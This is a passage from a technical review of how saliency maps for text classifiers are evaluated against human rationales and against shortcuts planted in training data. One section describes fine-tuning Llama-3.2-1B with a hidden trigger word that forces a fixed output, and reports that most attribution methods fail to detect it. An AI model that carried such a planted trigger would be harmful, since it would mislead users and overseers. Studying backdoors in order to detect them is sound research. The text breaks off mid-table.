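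The couch example is harder to classify. "Sits" and "laying" make the two sentences contradict each other, and removing them reduced the probability of the predicted class from almost 1 to almost 0. Yet when the classifier saw only those two words, it gave that class almost no probability. Carton and colleagues call this a failure of the metric, because the rationale is truly sufficient and the model hasn't learned the expected rule. I think the score is right about the classifier, which can't make its prediction from those two words, and wrong only as a judgement on the annotator. The low score may also reflect how RoBERTa reacts to a two-word input.

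A classifier can be more accurate on rationales than on full texts even when the rationales score low on sufficiency. When RoBERTa was given only the human rationales from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, its accuracy went up, although the rationales' average sufficiency was 0.85. RoBERTa was more accurate on rationales than on full texts in four of the six datasets, in some cases only after training on rationales.

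A human rationale can score poorly on sufficiency because the score is based on the probability of the class the model predicted, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the example review "negative" with a probability of 0.70, but gives "negative" only 0.10 when it reads just the human rationale, "acting is superb". The rationale corrects the mistake, but its sufficiency score, measured as the drop in probability, is 0.60, which is very poor.

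### What low agreement can mean

Annotators mark the words that justify a label, while a saliency map should show the words the model used. The two selections need to match only if the model is right for the reasons a person would give. In the review of the film about Iran, suppose the map highlights "Iran" and the annotator marks "disappointed", so the overlap is zero. The classifier may have relied on "disappointed", in which case the map is wrong, or on "Iran", in which case the map has correctly revealed a bad rule. Zero overlap is consistent with both, and high overlap is just as ambiguous. To find out which words the classifier relied on, the evaluator has to change the text and run the classifier again.

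Even a good classifier may not need the words that experts consider decisive. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, trained classifiers to read pathology reports and identify where a cancer started, out of 69 possible sites. Their rationales came from the quality control of an automatic coding system. Specialists who disagreed with the system's diagnosis entered the right one and highlighted the text that supported it. The highlights covered about 4% of a report on average. Metzner and colleagues trained the same model on three versions of the data and tested each on full reports:

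| Training text | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| Reports without the rationales | 0.881 | 0.553 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 |

Macro F1 gives every cancer site equal weight, so the slightly larger fall from 0.567 to 0.553 suggests that the words the specialists marked mattered more for rare cancers. Overall, the model learned almost as well without them, possibly because the reports repeat the diagnosis elsewhere. A second model's attention overlapped with the specialists' rationales about as much when it was trained without the marked passages as when it was trained on full reports. Whatever the reason, a faithful map for such a classifier could highlight many words that no specialist marked.

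### Training towards human rationales

If a classifier relies on the wrong words, developers can try to train it to rely on the human rationale, the words that people marked. The usual approach, of which attention regularisation is one example, adds an explanation loss, L_expl, to the ordinary classification loss, L_cls. The explanation loss penalises differences between the human rationale and a saliency map computed during training. An early study, *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), found that human judges preferred the explanations of a model whose attention had been trained this way, but their preference doesn't show that the training changed which words the model relied on.

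Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the reasons change. They trained a version of RoBERTa on SST-2 and used its top-layer attention as the map in the explanation loss. They then computed saliency maps with methods that had played no part in training, including ALTI and DecompX, which both trace information through all the layers. If the classifier had really come to rely on the marked words, these maps should have moved towards the human rationales too. The agreement scores below are areas under a curve, where 100 is perfect. The F1 scores are for SST-2 and for the longer reviews in Movies, which the model never trained on:

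| Training | Attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST-2 | F1, Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| With attention in the loss | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.6 | 93.1 |
| With attention rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 90.8 | 89.6 |

In the second row, agreement more than doubled for attention but hardly changed for DecompX, so the training would look successful to anyone who checked only the attention maps. Only the top layer's attention had become more plausible. The classifier could apparently reduce the explanation loss by rearranging its last layer while the layers below continued to mix in information from other words.

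For the third row, Ferreira and colleagues used attention rollout, which a change to a single layer can't easily satisfy. When they simply added it to the loss, almost nothing happened, because the training favoured correct labels over plausible maps. They then required the explanation loss to stay below a fixed limit:

minimise L_cls, subject to L_expl ≤ b

This moved all the maps towards the human rationales, but F1 fell on both datasets. With gradient times input instead of rollout, F1 on Movies fell to 75.8 and varied widely between training runs. So the higher F1 on Movies in the second row came with little sign that the model had changed what it relied on, and the training that did seem to change this lowered F1.

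The experiment covers one pretrained model and one task. ALTI and DecompX are also attribution methods with their own errors, so their agreement is strong evidence of what the classifier relies on, but not proof. The SST-2 rationales are phrases that a rule selected for their strong sentiment ratings, and they weren't marked as reasons. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge this kind of training by the same saliency map that was used in it.

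Resck, Raimundo and Poco avoid putting a map in the loss at all. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, they train the classifier to respond more strongly to the human rationale than to random words from the same text. For one text, the added loss is

L_rationale = −log [exp g(r) / Σⱼ exp g(rⱼ)]

Here *g* is the logit of the correct class, *r* is the human rationale on its own, and the sum runs over *r* and a few random selections of words. The total loss is w₁ · L_cls + w₂ · L_rationale, where the two weights add up to 1. The researchers trained 30 versions of each classifier with different weights and chose one that seemed a good compromise. These are some of the changes compared with training on labels only, using LIME for the saliency maps:

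| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain, logistic regression | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movies, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

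Resck and colleagues reverse sufficiency, so every positive number in the table is an improvement. For the language models, plausibility rose a little and accuracy fell slightly. Logistic regression gained the most plausibility on HateXplain but lost more than nine points of accuracy. Some of the worst explanations improved more than the averages show. About half of the best-explained posts for DistilBERT on HateXplain already had a perfect AUPRC, and leaving those out raises the gain from 1.1 to 3.3 points. However, Resck and colleagues chose the versions using results on the test data, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are.

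They read the better sufficiency scores as a sign that the explanations stayed faithful, but I doubt that the scores show this. The added loss trains the classifier to give confident answers to short fragments, and sufficiency measures that same confidence. A classifier trained this way might keep its prediction for many selections of words, including poor ones. The small losses in comprehensiveness would fit this account. Comparing sufficiency scores for random words before and after the training would help settle this.

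Metzner and colleagues used rationales more simply, as extra training texts, each with the same label as the report it came from. Adding 96,679 rationales to 87,252 reports raised accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, which is within the margin of error. Adding the same number of new reports raised it to 0.903. The second model, which has an extra attention mechanism for phrases, gained more from the rationales in macro F1, which rose from 0.597 to 0.617, but new reports again raised it further, to 0.625. Keeping only the more sufficient rationales gave inconsistent results.

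The rationales did slightly increase the overlap between the second model's attention and the specialists' highlights, but new reports had a similar effect for one of its two attention mechanisms. This overlap was measured with attention weights, so Ferreira and colleagues' warning applies here too. Metzner and colleagues recommend that developers who mainly want accuracy label more documents instead of marking rationales.

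### What language models mark when asked to explain

A large language model can also produce a rationale directly if a user asks which words mattered most. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues compared such self-explanations with saliency maps in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024). To measure plausibility, they asked the model for the words that support the correct label and computed token F1 against human rationales. To measure faithfulness, they asked about the predicted label, masked the chosen words and counted how often the prediction changed. This flip rate is a simple form of comprehensiveness.

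The test didn't work on models straight out of the box. Several of them answered "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, for more than 80% of the pairs in e-SNLI. For Mistral and Llama-2, masking the entire text changed almost none of the answers, so no choice of words could have looked faithful. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on each task. On e-SNLI, this gave the following results, with token F1 (out of 100) before the slash and the flip rate after it:

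| Source of the words | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 35 / 16% | 44 / 33% | 30 / 22% |
| Gradient | 50 / 50% | 47 / 47% | 45 / 45% |
| Random words | 27 / 27% | 27 / 27% | 27 / 28% |
| Human rationale | – / 50% | – / 50% | – / 51% |

The words that Mistral and Llama-3 named matched the annotators' choices better than random words did, but masking them changed the prediction less often than masking random words. This is probably partly a side effect of the method, because the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask. On short biographies of medical professionals, Llama-3's self-explanations were more plausible than its best saliency map (60 against 47) but had a lower flip rate (16% against 19%). Across all three datasets, the best saliency map had a higher flip rate than the self-explanation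 for every fine-tuned model.

Masking the human rationales usually changed the prediction at least as often as masking the words from any saliency map. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that human rationales had fairly good comprehensiveness for RoBERTa, although the two studies may seem to contradict each other. In both, strong models often needed the words that people marked.

Newer papers disagree about how much self-explanations can reveal about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and that self-explanations do help. Hong and Roth's results suggest that this depends on the format, since step-by-step reasoning helped their observer but naming the most important word didn't. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*,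 consider self-explanations highly plausible and doubt that they are faithful, but think they can still help people decide what to do.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make self-explanations more faithful through training. The model learns to name the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential for its prediction, rather than learning from human rationales. This is a better target than a person's opinion of the text, but it includes any mistakes the attribution method makes.

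### Plausibility as a goal

Some researchers think that explanations should be trained and judged by agreement with people. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, presents ExpNet, a small network that learns from rationales how to turn a classifier's attention weights into a highlight. For each token, it receives 24 weights from the last layer of BERT. They come from 12 sets of attention weights, and show how strongly the marker at the start of the text draws on the token and how strongly the token draws on the marker. BERT itself doesn't change. ExpNet learned from two tasks at a time and was tested on a third, with these token F1 scores:

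| Test data | ExpNet | Best of 12 other methods | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |

ExpNet agreed best with annotators on all three datasets, and on CoLA it was the only method to beat random marking. Some of its lead is probably because it can mark a different number of words in each text, while the other methods always marked the dataset's average number. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on HateXplain and CoLA when scored only on how they ranked the words.

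Mihaila defends plausibility as the "more principled" standard for high-stakes uses, arguing that tests that remove words create unfamiliar inputs, that models can compensate for missing words, and that nobody has a true explanation to check the results against. These criticisms are fair, but they show only that faithfulness is hard to measure. Agreement with annotators is easier to measure because it is a different property. Mihaila accepts part of this point and advises readers to treat ExpNet's highlights as aligned with annotators' reasoning rather than as the truth.

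ExpNet learns only from texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and Mihaila tests it only on such texts, although the words a person would point to and the words the model relies on are most likely to differ when the prediction is wrong. ExpNet also has no access to the classification head, the last step that turns BERT's output into a label, so it would highlight the same words even if a developer reversed the head to turn every "positive" into "negative".

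The main objection to this goal, which Jacovi and Goldberg raised, is that plausible explanations discourage doubt. Sun warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, especially in high-stakes settings. Suppose a pathology classifier recognises lung cancer from the name of a chest clinic in the report. A highlighter trained on specialists' rationales might mark "carcinoma of the lung" instead. An oncologist would find this convincing, and the hospital would discover the problem only when reports arrived from another clinic.

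Resck and colleagues defend a narrower version of the goal. They agree that nobody should train an explanation method to persuade, but see no harm in training the classifier to rely on better evidence and then explaining it with an ordinary method such as LIME. This answers the ethical objection if the evidence the classifier relies on changes. Ferreira and colleagues' experiment shows that training aimed at the classifier can change little more than the saliency map, so researchers need to check whether the classifier itself has changed.

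Plausible highlights can also be useful without being faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) lists several such uses for written rationales, including helping annotators and suggesting hypotheses, but says that a plausible rationale does not identify what drove a decision. A highlight that helps a doctor find the key sentence in a trial report is useful in the same way, provided it is labeled "possible evidence" and not "why the model decided".

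## Testing saliency maps on shortcuts planted in the data

An evaluator usually doesn't know which words a classifier relied on, but can get around this by planting a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. If the evaluator chooses the words that decide the label and trains a classifier on that data, they know which words a faithful map should highlight. They can then score the map without deleting words or asking annotators. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol for testing which attribution methods would help a developer discover shortcuts.

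### Planting a rule and checking that the classifier learned it

The evaluator first chooses a type of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues tested three, using tokens that don't occur in the original data (written here as #0, #1 and #c):

- Single token: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if #c is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label.

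Second, the evaluator creates synthetic examples by picking random texts from the original data, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the labels by the rule. If label 0 is "negative", then "The plot #0 is thin but the acting is superb" is labeled negative. Bastings and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 20% with these examples. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

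They then trained one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. The first should get almost everything right, and BERT's lowest accuracy across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut was 99.7%. The second should do no better than chance, and it scored 50%. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels, so the first classifier must have used the planted tokens. On ordinary texts, the first classifier was almost as accurate as the second.

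These checks are less conclusive for the two-token shortcuts. A classifier that ignored #c and always followed #0 or #1 would also get 100% accuracy on the test texts, because they all contain #c. Training texts with only one of the shortcut tokens discourage this, but the evaluator could rule it out by testing the classifier on texts without #c.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues score a saliency map in two ways. If *k* is the number of planted tokens in a text and *N* is the number of test texts, then

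precision at k = (1/N) Σ (number of planted tokens among the top k) / k

mean rank = (1/N) Σ (rank of the lowest-ranked planted token)

Suppose a map ranks #0 first and #c seventh. Only one of the top two tokens is planted, so precision is 0.5. The rank is 7 because a reader must go through seven tokens to find both. A perfect map has a precision of 1 and a rank equal to *k*.

### Results for BERT and an LSTM

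The experiments used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The classifiers were BERT and the older BiLSTM (LSTM for short). These are the precision scores on SST-2:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
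| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect, scoring at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations. Its two lower scores, 0.87 and 0.96, were on the long IMDB reviews. The L1 norm did equally well, but the mean of the same gradients never scored above 0.46, so performance depended heavily on how the gradient vector was turned into one number.

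Gradient times input ranked the planted token first in only 29% of the SST-2 texts, even though the classifier was using that token to get almost every label right. Integrated Gradients did no better with a baseline of zeros, and its results with other baselines varied widely. On the single-token shortcut, the padding-token baseline scored 0.79 on SST-2 and 0.28 on IMDB, while the mask-token baseline scored 0.71 and 0.99. A developer who compared these two baselines only on SST-2 would have chosen the padding token, which did poorly on IMDB's longer reviews.

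The ranking of the methods changed with the LSTM. Gradient times input found the single token every time on all three datasets. The L2 norm found it in only 37% of the toxicity comments and scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on every two-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy.

Methods that succeeded on single-token shortcuts often did not succeed on token pairs. On IMDB, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 for the LSTM when the shortcut needed a context token. On the toxicity comments, LIME's score fell from 1.00 to 0.59 for BERT.

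The L2 norm's advantage on pairs may come partly from having no sign. In the IMDB case, gradient times input had a mean rank of 212, worse than the 161 for random scores. To do worse than chance, it must often have ranked one of the planted tokens near the bottom, which would happen if that token had a negative score. The L2 norm can't fail in this way. Its advantage on single tokens must have another cause.

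Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm to BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. They trained only one model per setting, so some of the smaller differences might not repeat. Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.99 and 0.29.

### Weaker shortcuts and newer models

BERT dates from 2018. About one in six training texts contained the planted shortcut, and the rule had no exceptions. Natural shortcuts are usually rarer and less reliable.

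Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker shortcuts in the training data of a generative model, GPT-2. They used short excerpts from IMDB reviews and replaced actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. At 1%, the model misclassified every review in which the actor and the sentiment conflicted. Accuracy on the conflicting reviews still fell by 4 points when each name was in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time.

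To test attribution methods, they put the "negative" actor and then a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two names. LIME and their own method both did this better than Integrated Gradients at every frequency they tried. Their method finds the attention heads (the units that compute separate sets of attention weights) whose output favours one label, and traces that output back to the tokens. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so it had an advantage in this test. They also warn that it may highlight a final full stop when the model has gathered information from the whole sentence there.

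Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, planted a trigger in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned it to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and to answer normally otherwise. This is text generation rather than classification, but the right answer is equally clear. They trained a mild version, which kept its general abilities, and a strong version, whose accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from about 50% to 8%. Both versions responded to the trigger every time. The scores below are roughly the share of the positive attribution that fell on the trigger:

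| Method | Strong version | Mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Occlusion's perfect score is not surprising, because the trigger is a single word and occlusion tests words one at a time. The second column is more worrying, because the mild version is closer to a model that someone would deploy, and every method almost completely missed a word that controlled the model's output. Lee and colleagues don't explain this result, but they attribute the poor scores of Integrated Gradients to its intermediate points, which match no real text.

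Both newer studies confirm that Integrated Gradients can do badly on language models. Neither tested the gradient's L2 norm, the best method for BERT, so they don't show whether it also works for GPT-2 or Llama.

Researchers still use planted shortcuts to test explanations of image classifiers. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, with a different colour for each class, and trains a separate classifier at each rate. As the rate rises, the classifiers rely more on the block and do worse on images without it. An attribution method's scores for the real content of the images should track this change. Varying the rate avoids judging a method on one extreme case.

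### Ordinary words as the planted signal

An invented token like #0 is conspicuous and has no meaning from pretraining. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) instead used two of the most common English words. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. Because the labels were random, nothing else in a review could predict them. A recurrent network with attention learned the rule and reached over 97% accuracy. It gave the articles 8.6% of its attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words, so anyone reading the attention map would have missed the rule.

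In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were there to mislead. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network 11 times with the matching articles in the first half, these articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. The map clearly highlighted the right words in one run but not in others, so any result from a single run calls for caution. Models with a built-in selector, like that of Lei and colleagues, selected almost only articles, but sometimes picked the misleading ones.

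Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use the absence of a signal. If only positive reviews contained a planted word, a classifier could call a review negative because the word was missing, and a saliency map would have no token to highlight as the reason. The single-token test of Bastings and colleagues mostly avoids this problem, because a classifier that learned only #1 would judge texts with #0 by their ordinary words and get many of them wrong.

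They advise developers who want to explain a real classifier to first train a similar one on data with a known shortcut and check that the chosen saliency method finds it. This is probably the best use of planted shortcuts, since the ranking of methods varies so much between models and datasets. The developer still has to assume that a method that finds the planted shortcut will also find a natural one.

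Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, use grammatical gender as the known answer. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. The classifier has to say which version it is reading. In one dataset they changed only the words for the subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the other they changed all gendered words, so the aunt became an uncle. The score, called mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total that falls on the changed words:

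mass accuracy = Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

The scores *sⱼ* add up to 1, and *hⱼ* is 1 for a changed word and 0 for any other.

They trained different parts of BERT to see how this affected the maps. On the dataset with all gendered words changed, every trained version classified between 98.7% and 99.8% of the sentences correctly, but their maps differed. Training only the classification head and the embeddings produced better maps than training only a new head or fine-tuning the attention layers as well. A small one-layer model without pretraining had even better maps.

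Wilming and colleagues blame gender stereotypes that BERT learned in pretraining, such as an association between women and kitchens. That is possible, but a one-layer model is also much easier to explain than a twelve-layer one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

The answer key is also a problem, because it lists words statistically associated with the label, and a classifier might rely on something else. If BERT did use "kitchen", a map that highlights "kitchen" would be faithful but score lower. A baseline that doesn't use the classifier, and scores words only by how they vary with the label in the data, did better than every attribution method applied to BERT. The benchmark therefore doesn't test faithfulness directly. Wilming and colleagues chose this standard deliberately and don't expect any method to meet it perfectly.

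Integrated Gradients was the best method for every version of BERT in GECOBench, while the L2 norm was clearly the best in Bastings and colleagues' tests. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Precision at *k* depends only on the top of the ranking, whereas mass accuracy depends on all the scores. A method that ranks the right word first but gives moderate scores to many others does well on precision and poorly on mass accuracy.

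### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In all these tests the evaluator knows what the shortcut is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who don't. Their experiments used images, and in one task a classifier estimated age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag to all training images of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the pre-puberty class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

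They then measured how similar various maps looked, on a scale where values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: the shortcut model's map and a map of only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag absent: the shortcut model's map and the normal model's map | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
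| Tag present: the normal model's map and a map of only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The methods can confirm a user's suspicion that the tag matters. When the user applies them to an image that contains the tag, the map mostly highlights it (first row). This confirmation is unreliable, though, because maps for a model that ignores the tag often highlight it too (last row).

The second row covers a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without it. Guided Backprop produces similar maps for the two models, so nothing would seem wrong. The other two methods produce different maps, but a user with only one model can't compare them, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods did poorly, even if the user knew about the blur.

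Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median answer was 4 without an explanation. With gradient-based maps it was 3, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people less confident in the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. The only group with a median of 2 had been warned and used a different tool, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

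*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. Text might be easier than images, since a developer can list the words that rank highest across thousands of reviews and look for odd ones. This would probably expose #0 or "Bumfuzzle", but would be less likely to expose "the", which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

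## Why a saliency map can point to the wrong words

Tests with planted shortcuts show that a saliency map can miss the word that decided a label, but they rarely show why. Some attribution methods favour certain words and positions regardless of what the classifier has learned. The format is another cause, because one score per token can't describe everything a transformer does with a sentence. These causes have different signs, and an evaluator who doubts a highlight can check it by editing the text.

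### Preferences for certain words and positions

If a classifier has nothing to learn, its maps should not favour any word or position. Kamp and colleagues created this situation in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by generating sequences of 20 tokens and giving them random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another had only full stops and commas, and in a third every token was a different punctuation mark. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 version of BERT, on each dataset with ten random seeds. As expected, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

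Kamp and colleagues then computed maps with six attribution methods and recorded the top token of each map. If a method had no preferences, every position and every type of token would come top equally often. They measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). These are some of the results, with BERT before the slash and ModernBERT after it:

| Method | Position, full stops and commas | Token type, full stops and commas | Position, all marks different | Token type, all marks different |
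|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.23 |

When ModernBERT was given full stops and commas, the gradient scored the first token of the sequence much higher than the others. Integrated Gradients scored positions more evenly but gave full stops higher scores than commas. Across the three datasets, ModernBERT's maps tended to be less biased by position than BERT's but more biased by token type, so the newer model did not solve the problem.

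Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers. The output of a model trained on random labels can still depend more on the first token than on the others, and a map that shows this is faithful. But the six methods produced different patterns for the same classifiers, so the classifiers can't be the only cause.

Sufficiency did not reveal any of this. On the dataset where all marks differ, average sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00 for every method, which is normally an excellent score, and comprehensiveness was also about zero. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures can't detect such biases when a model has failed to learn its task. Their setup made this result likely, because their formulas use the probability of the correct label, which averages one half for any input when the labels are random and balanced. Still, two scores near zero are a warning that the classifier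 may hardly respond to its input.

They also tested a task that the models could learn, detecting causal statements. Each text had three sentences, either all with a causal statement or all without one, and the dataset included all six orders of the same three sentences. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, the highlight should stay on it in every order, but BERT's highlights leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. LIME mostly highlighted verbs such as "produce" and "increases" for BERT, while Integrated Gradients highlighted a mixture of causal verbs, punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate" for ModernBERT, even though both models had F1 scores above 0.98.

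An evaluator can check whether saliency maps favour full stops or first words by counting where the top token falls across a few hundred texts. Reordering sentences whose order doesn't matter is a stricter check, because the highlight should move with the words. The evaluator can also fine-tune a copy of the classifier on shuffled labels. If the copy's maps favour the same full stops or first words, the evaluator can learn little about the task from those highlights.

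### Prominence in the input

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that attribution methods respond mainly to how much a feature stands out in the input, and only slightly to whether it predicts the label. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the second, half of the images of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. They then computed saliency maps for the same test images with and without the watermark, using five methods, including Integrated Gradients.

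The first classifier clearly relied on the watermark. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separated the classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal. But its maps were similar to those of the other classifiers. In all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, while whether the watermark had been informative or noise during training explained only 2% to 3%.

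Clark and colleagues also reversed the encoding of the images, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had large values. The images contained the same information, and the classifiers learned about as well as before. For two of the methods, however, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area under all three conditions. The importance scores from those methods apparently depended on the size of the input values.

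All of this evidence comes from photographs and a single type of convolutional network, which is very different from a transformer. A similar problem could occur in text classifiers, because under gradient times input a token could get a high score just for having a large embedding, but this remains a hypothesis. An evaluator could test it by ranking words by the length of their embedding vectors, without using the classifier's predictions, and checking how closely the saliency map follows that ranking.

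The results are also uncertain evidence about faithfulness, because a feature can affect a classifier without predicting the label. The classifier trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on ordinary images but 0.87 when half of them had a watermark. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show what affected the classifier's prediction.

An uninformative feature can even improve a classifier's predictions. Suppose that "terrifying" is a bad sign in most film reviews but not in reviews of horror films, and that horror films get as many good reviews as bad ones. The word "horror" then doesn't predict the label by itself, but the classifier can give it a positive weight to cancel the negative weight of "terrifying". Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A map that highlights "horror" would be faithful, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that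 the classifier rates horror films more highly than others.

### What one score per token can't express

Many attribution methods treat the output as a sum, with each token adding its own amount. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that transformers can't compute such a sum, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. Take the inputs "superb", "superb superb" and "superb superb superb". Each repetition would add the same amount to a sum, but attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the transformer's output doesn't change.

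The proof leaves out the position information that real models add to each embedding, so Leemann and colleagues also trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word weights. Each repetition of the word "perfect" raises that sum by the same amount, but the outputs of these models barely changed when the word was repeated. A simple network without attention captured the increase fairly well.

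Their alternative gives each token two numbers, a value *v* and an importance *s*. The difference between the logits of the two classes is then

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A token's value is what it would contribute alone, and its importance determines how much it counts next to other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, the model built on these two scores predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. It was not clearly better at ranking tokens, since SHAP did equally well on average in a test that deleted tokens in ranked order.

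Two numbers per token are still not enough for some phrases. F is always an average of the values, so if "never" and "fails" both have negative values, no choice of importances can make "never fails" positive. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this phrase as their main example, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier gives these logits for "positive" (the numbers are invented):

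| Input | Logit |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 3 |
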